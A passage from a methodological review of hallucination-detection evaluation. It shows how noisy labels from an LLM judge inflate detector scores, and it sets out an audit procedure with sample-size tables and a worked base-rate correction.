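The noise experiments on TRIVIA+ show how large this effect can be. Chen and colleagues tested detectors against their clean human labels and against labels from an LLM judge, about a quarter of which were wrong. The table gives F1 and accuracy for the four detectors they tested on both sets of labels.

| Detector | F1, clean labels | F1, judge's labels | Accuracy, clean labels | Accuracy, judge's labels |
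|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge with three examples (few-shot) | 0.692 | 0.929 | 73.8% | 93.0% |
| LLM judge with optimised prompt | 0.670 | 0.912 | 71.8% | 91.3% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.675 | 0.763 | 75.7% | 74.7% |
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 0.663 | 0.708 | 72.7% | 68.5% |

The four F1 scores are within about 0.03 of each other on clean labels, but on the judge's labels the few-shot detector scores 0.22 higher than the fine-tuned one and seems close to solving the task.

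The few-shot detector used the LLM judge's prompt with three examples added, and the optimised prompt was a reworked version of the few-shot one. The judge that produced the noisy labels was probably the plain LLM judge that the researchers also tested as a detector, since both were 74.9% accurate. The two high scores therefore mostly measure how closely a detector's outputs match the judge's.

We can use the accuracy figures to estimate how often the few-shot detector and the judge were both wrong. The detector was wrong on 26.2% of responses and the judge on 25.1%, but they disagreed on only 7.0%. With two possible labels, they disagree exactly when one is wrong and the other is right, so both must have been wrong on (26.2 + 25.1 − 7.0) / 2 = 22.2% of responses. About 85% of the detector's errors counted as correct because the judge had made the same mistake.

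F1 also rose for the other two detectors, but their accuracy fell. F1's dependence on the base rate may explain this, since the plain LLM judge's precision and recall imply that it flagged about 47% of responses, while people flagged 35%.

Chen and colleagues changed 15% of the test labels in three other ways. When they flipped labels at random, F1 fell by 0.04 to 0.09. When they replaced final labels with votes from dissenting annotators, it fell by 0.03 to 0.06. When those votes all came from particular annotators, it changed by less than 0.02. They suggest that people's mistakes fall on hard cases, where detectors are often wrong anyway, whereas random flips also affect easy ones. If so, the label error rate alone can't predict how much a detector's score will change.

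Noise in the training labels did less damage. The fine-tuned detector's F1 on clean test labels was 0.663 after training on clean labels and 0.631 to 0.643 after training on noisy ones. The F1 of the few-shot detector, which uses only three labelled examples, fell by at most 0.007. The test set has 645 responses, so chance could explain part of these small drops. The paper's introduction claims realistic noise hurts more than random noise, but its results show no significant difference between the two when the noise is in the training labels.

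Few other datasets allow such tests. Chen and colleagues reviewed 23 earlier datasets, including FaithBench (a 2025 collection of summaries with human labels), and found none with ready-made noisy training labels. But SHROOM and Mu-SHROOM publish each annotator's votes, which other researchers can use to construct noisy labels.

### An audit procedure

Researchers can check automatic labels with a moderate amount of human work:

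1. Draw one random sample from the responses that the grader labelled 1 and another from those it labelled 0. If the dataset covers several models or question sets, sample from each.
2. Have two people label every sampled response under a written criterion. They should not see the grader's label, the detector's score or each other's labels.
3. Ask a third person to settle the disagreements and to record whether each came from a slip, a faulty reference answer or an unclear criterion. Set aside responses that remain ambiguous, and report how many there were.
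4. Report the grader's false-positive and false-negative rates, weighting each sample by the size of the group it came from.
5. Correct the base rate.
6. Compare the detectors again using labels from a second grader, preferably a model from a different company with an independently written prompt.

The second step differs from the method in *Verifying the Verifiers*, where reviewers read a model's reasoning before deciding. That method finds errors with little effort, but the reasoning may sway the reviewers, and nobody checks the labels that no model flagged. It therefore can't provide an error rate for the whole dataset.

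The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the share of wrong labels in a group, such as all the responses labelled 1.

| Responses checked in the group | If 10% of them have wrong labels | If 30% of them have wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4–21% | 19–44% |
| 100 | 6–17% | 22–40% |
| 300 | 7–14% | 25–35% |
| 1,000 | 8–12% | 27–33% |

Checking only 50 items leaves a lot of uncertainty. One such check found 84% agreement with Claude's entity labels, with a confidence interval of 71% to 92%. Checking about 300 responses per group is a reasonable minimum for a dataset that others will use.

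These intervals assume independent responses. If the sample contains several answers to the same question, researchers should resample whole questions when they calculate the interval, as Valjakka and colleagues did. Their kappa of 0.808 on 300 answers had an interval of 0.73 to 0.88. For the 99 TruthfulQA answers alone, the interval was 0.54 to 0.82.

Suppose a grader flags 3,000 of 10,000 responses, and people check 300 from each group. They find that 225 of the flagged responses are really hallucinated (75%), as are 12 of the unflagged ones (4%). The corrected base rate is

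0.30 × 0.75 + 0.70 × 0.04 = 25.3%,

with an interval of about 23% to 27%, compared with the grader's 30%. The false-positive rate is 10% and the false-negative rate 11%. The second of these is much less certain, with an interval of roughly 7% to 18%, because it depends on only 12 missed hallucinations. If misses matter most, the extra checking should go to the unflagged responses.

If the error rates are already known, the corrected base rate is

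(judged rate − false-positive rate) / (1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate).

For the Llama-3-8B answers above, this gives (0.670 − 0.422) / (1 − 0.422 − 0.022) = 44.7%, as it should. But error rates from one model's answers may not apply to another's. With the same prompt, GPT-5-mini flagged 89.3% of Mistral-7B's answers. Correcting this figure with the error rates from Llama-3-8B's answers would give a base rate of 85%, but the annotator's was 51%. Each answering model therefore needs its own sample.

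Kuleshova and colleagues provide an example of the last step. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro relabel 703 CoQA answers from Gemma-3-4B that GPT-4o had already labelled. The labels matched on 641 of them (91%). GPT-4o had labelled only 22% of the answers as hallucinations, so this agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.74 if Gemini flagged a similar share.

| Detector | AUROC, GPT-4o's labels | AUROC, Gemini's labels |
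|---|---|---|
| INTRYGUE, averaging version | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| INTRYGUE, extreme-value version | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| EigenScore | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Lookback Lens | 0.62 | 0.61 |

The ranking of the methods barely changed. EigenScore and semantic entropy swapped places, but the differences between them are within the variation across repeated runs. So the comparison doesn't depend much on which of the two judges supplied the labels.

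Agreement between the two judges is weaker evidence that the labels are right, since the judges may share mistakes. Kuleshova and colleagues also report that GPT-4o agreed with people 80.8% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. However, they measured GPT-4o only on answers where all three annotators agreed. Based on the pairwise figures, these were about 71% of the answers, presumably the easier ones, and GPT-4o still got almost one in five of them wrong.

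The human-labelled sample can reveal mistakes that both judges share, so researchers should also calculate each detector's AUROC on it, using the same weights as in the fourth step. With 150 hallucinated and 150 non-hallucinated responses in a simple random sample, an AUROC of 0.85 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.81 to 0.89. That is precise enough to expose an inflated score like the 0.92 in the earlier example, but it usually isn't precise enough to rank detectors that differ by 0.01 or 0.02.
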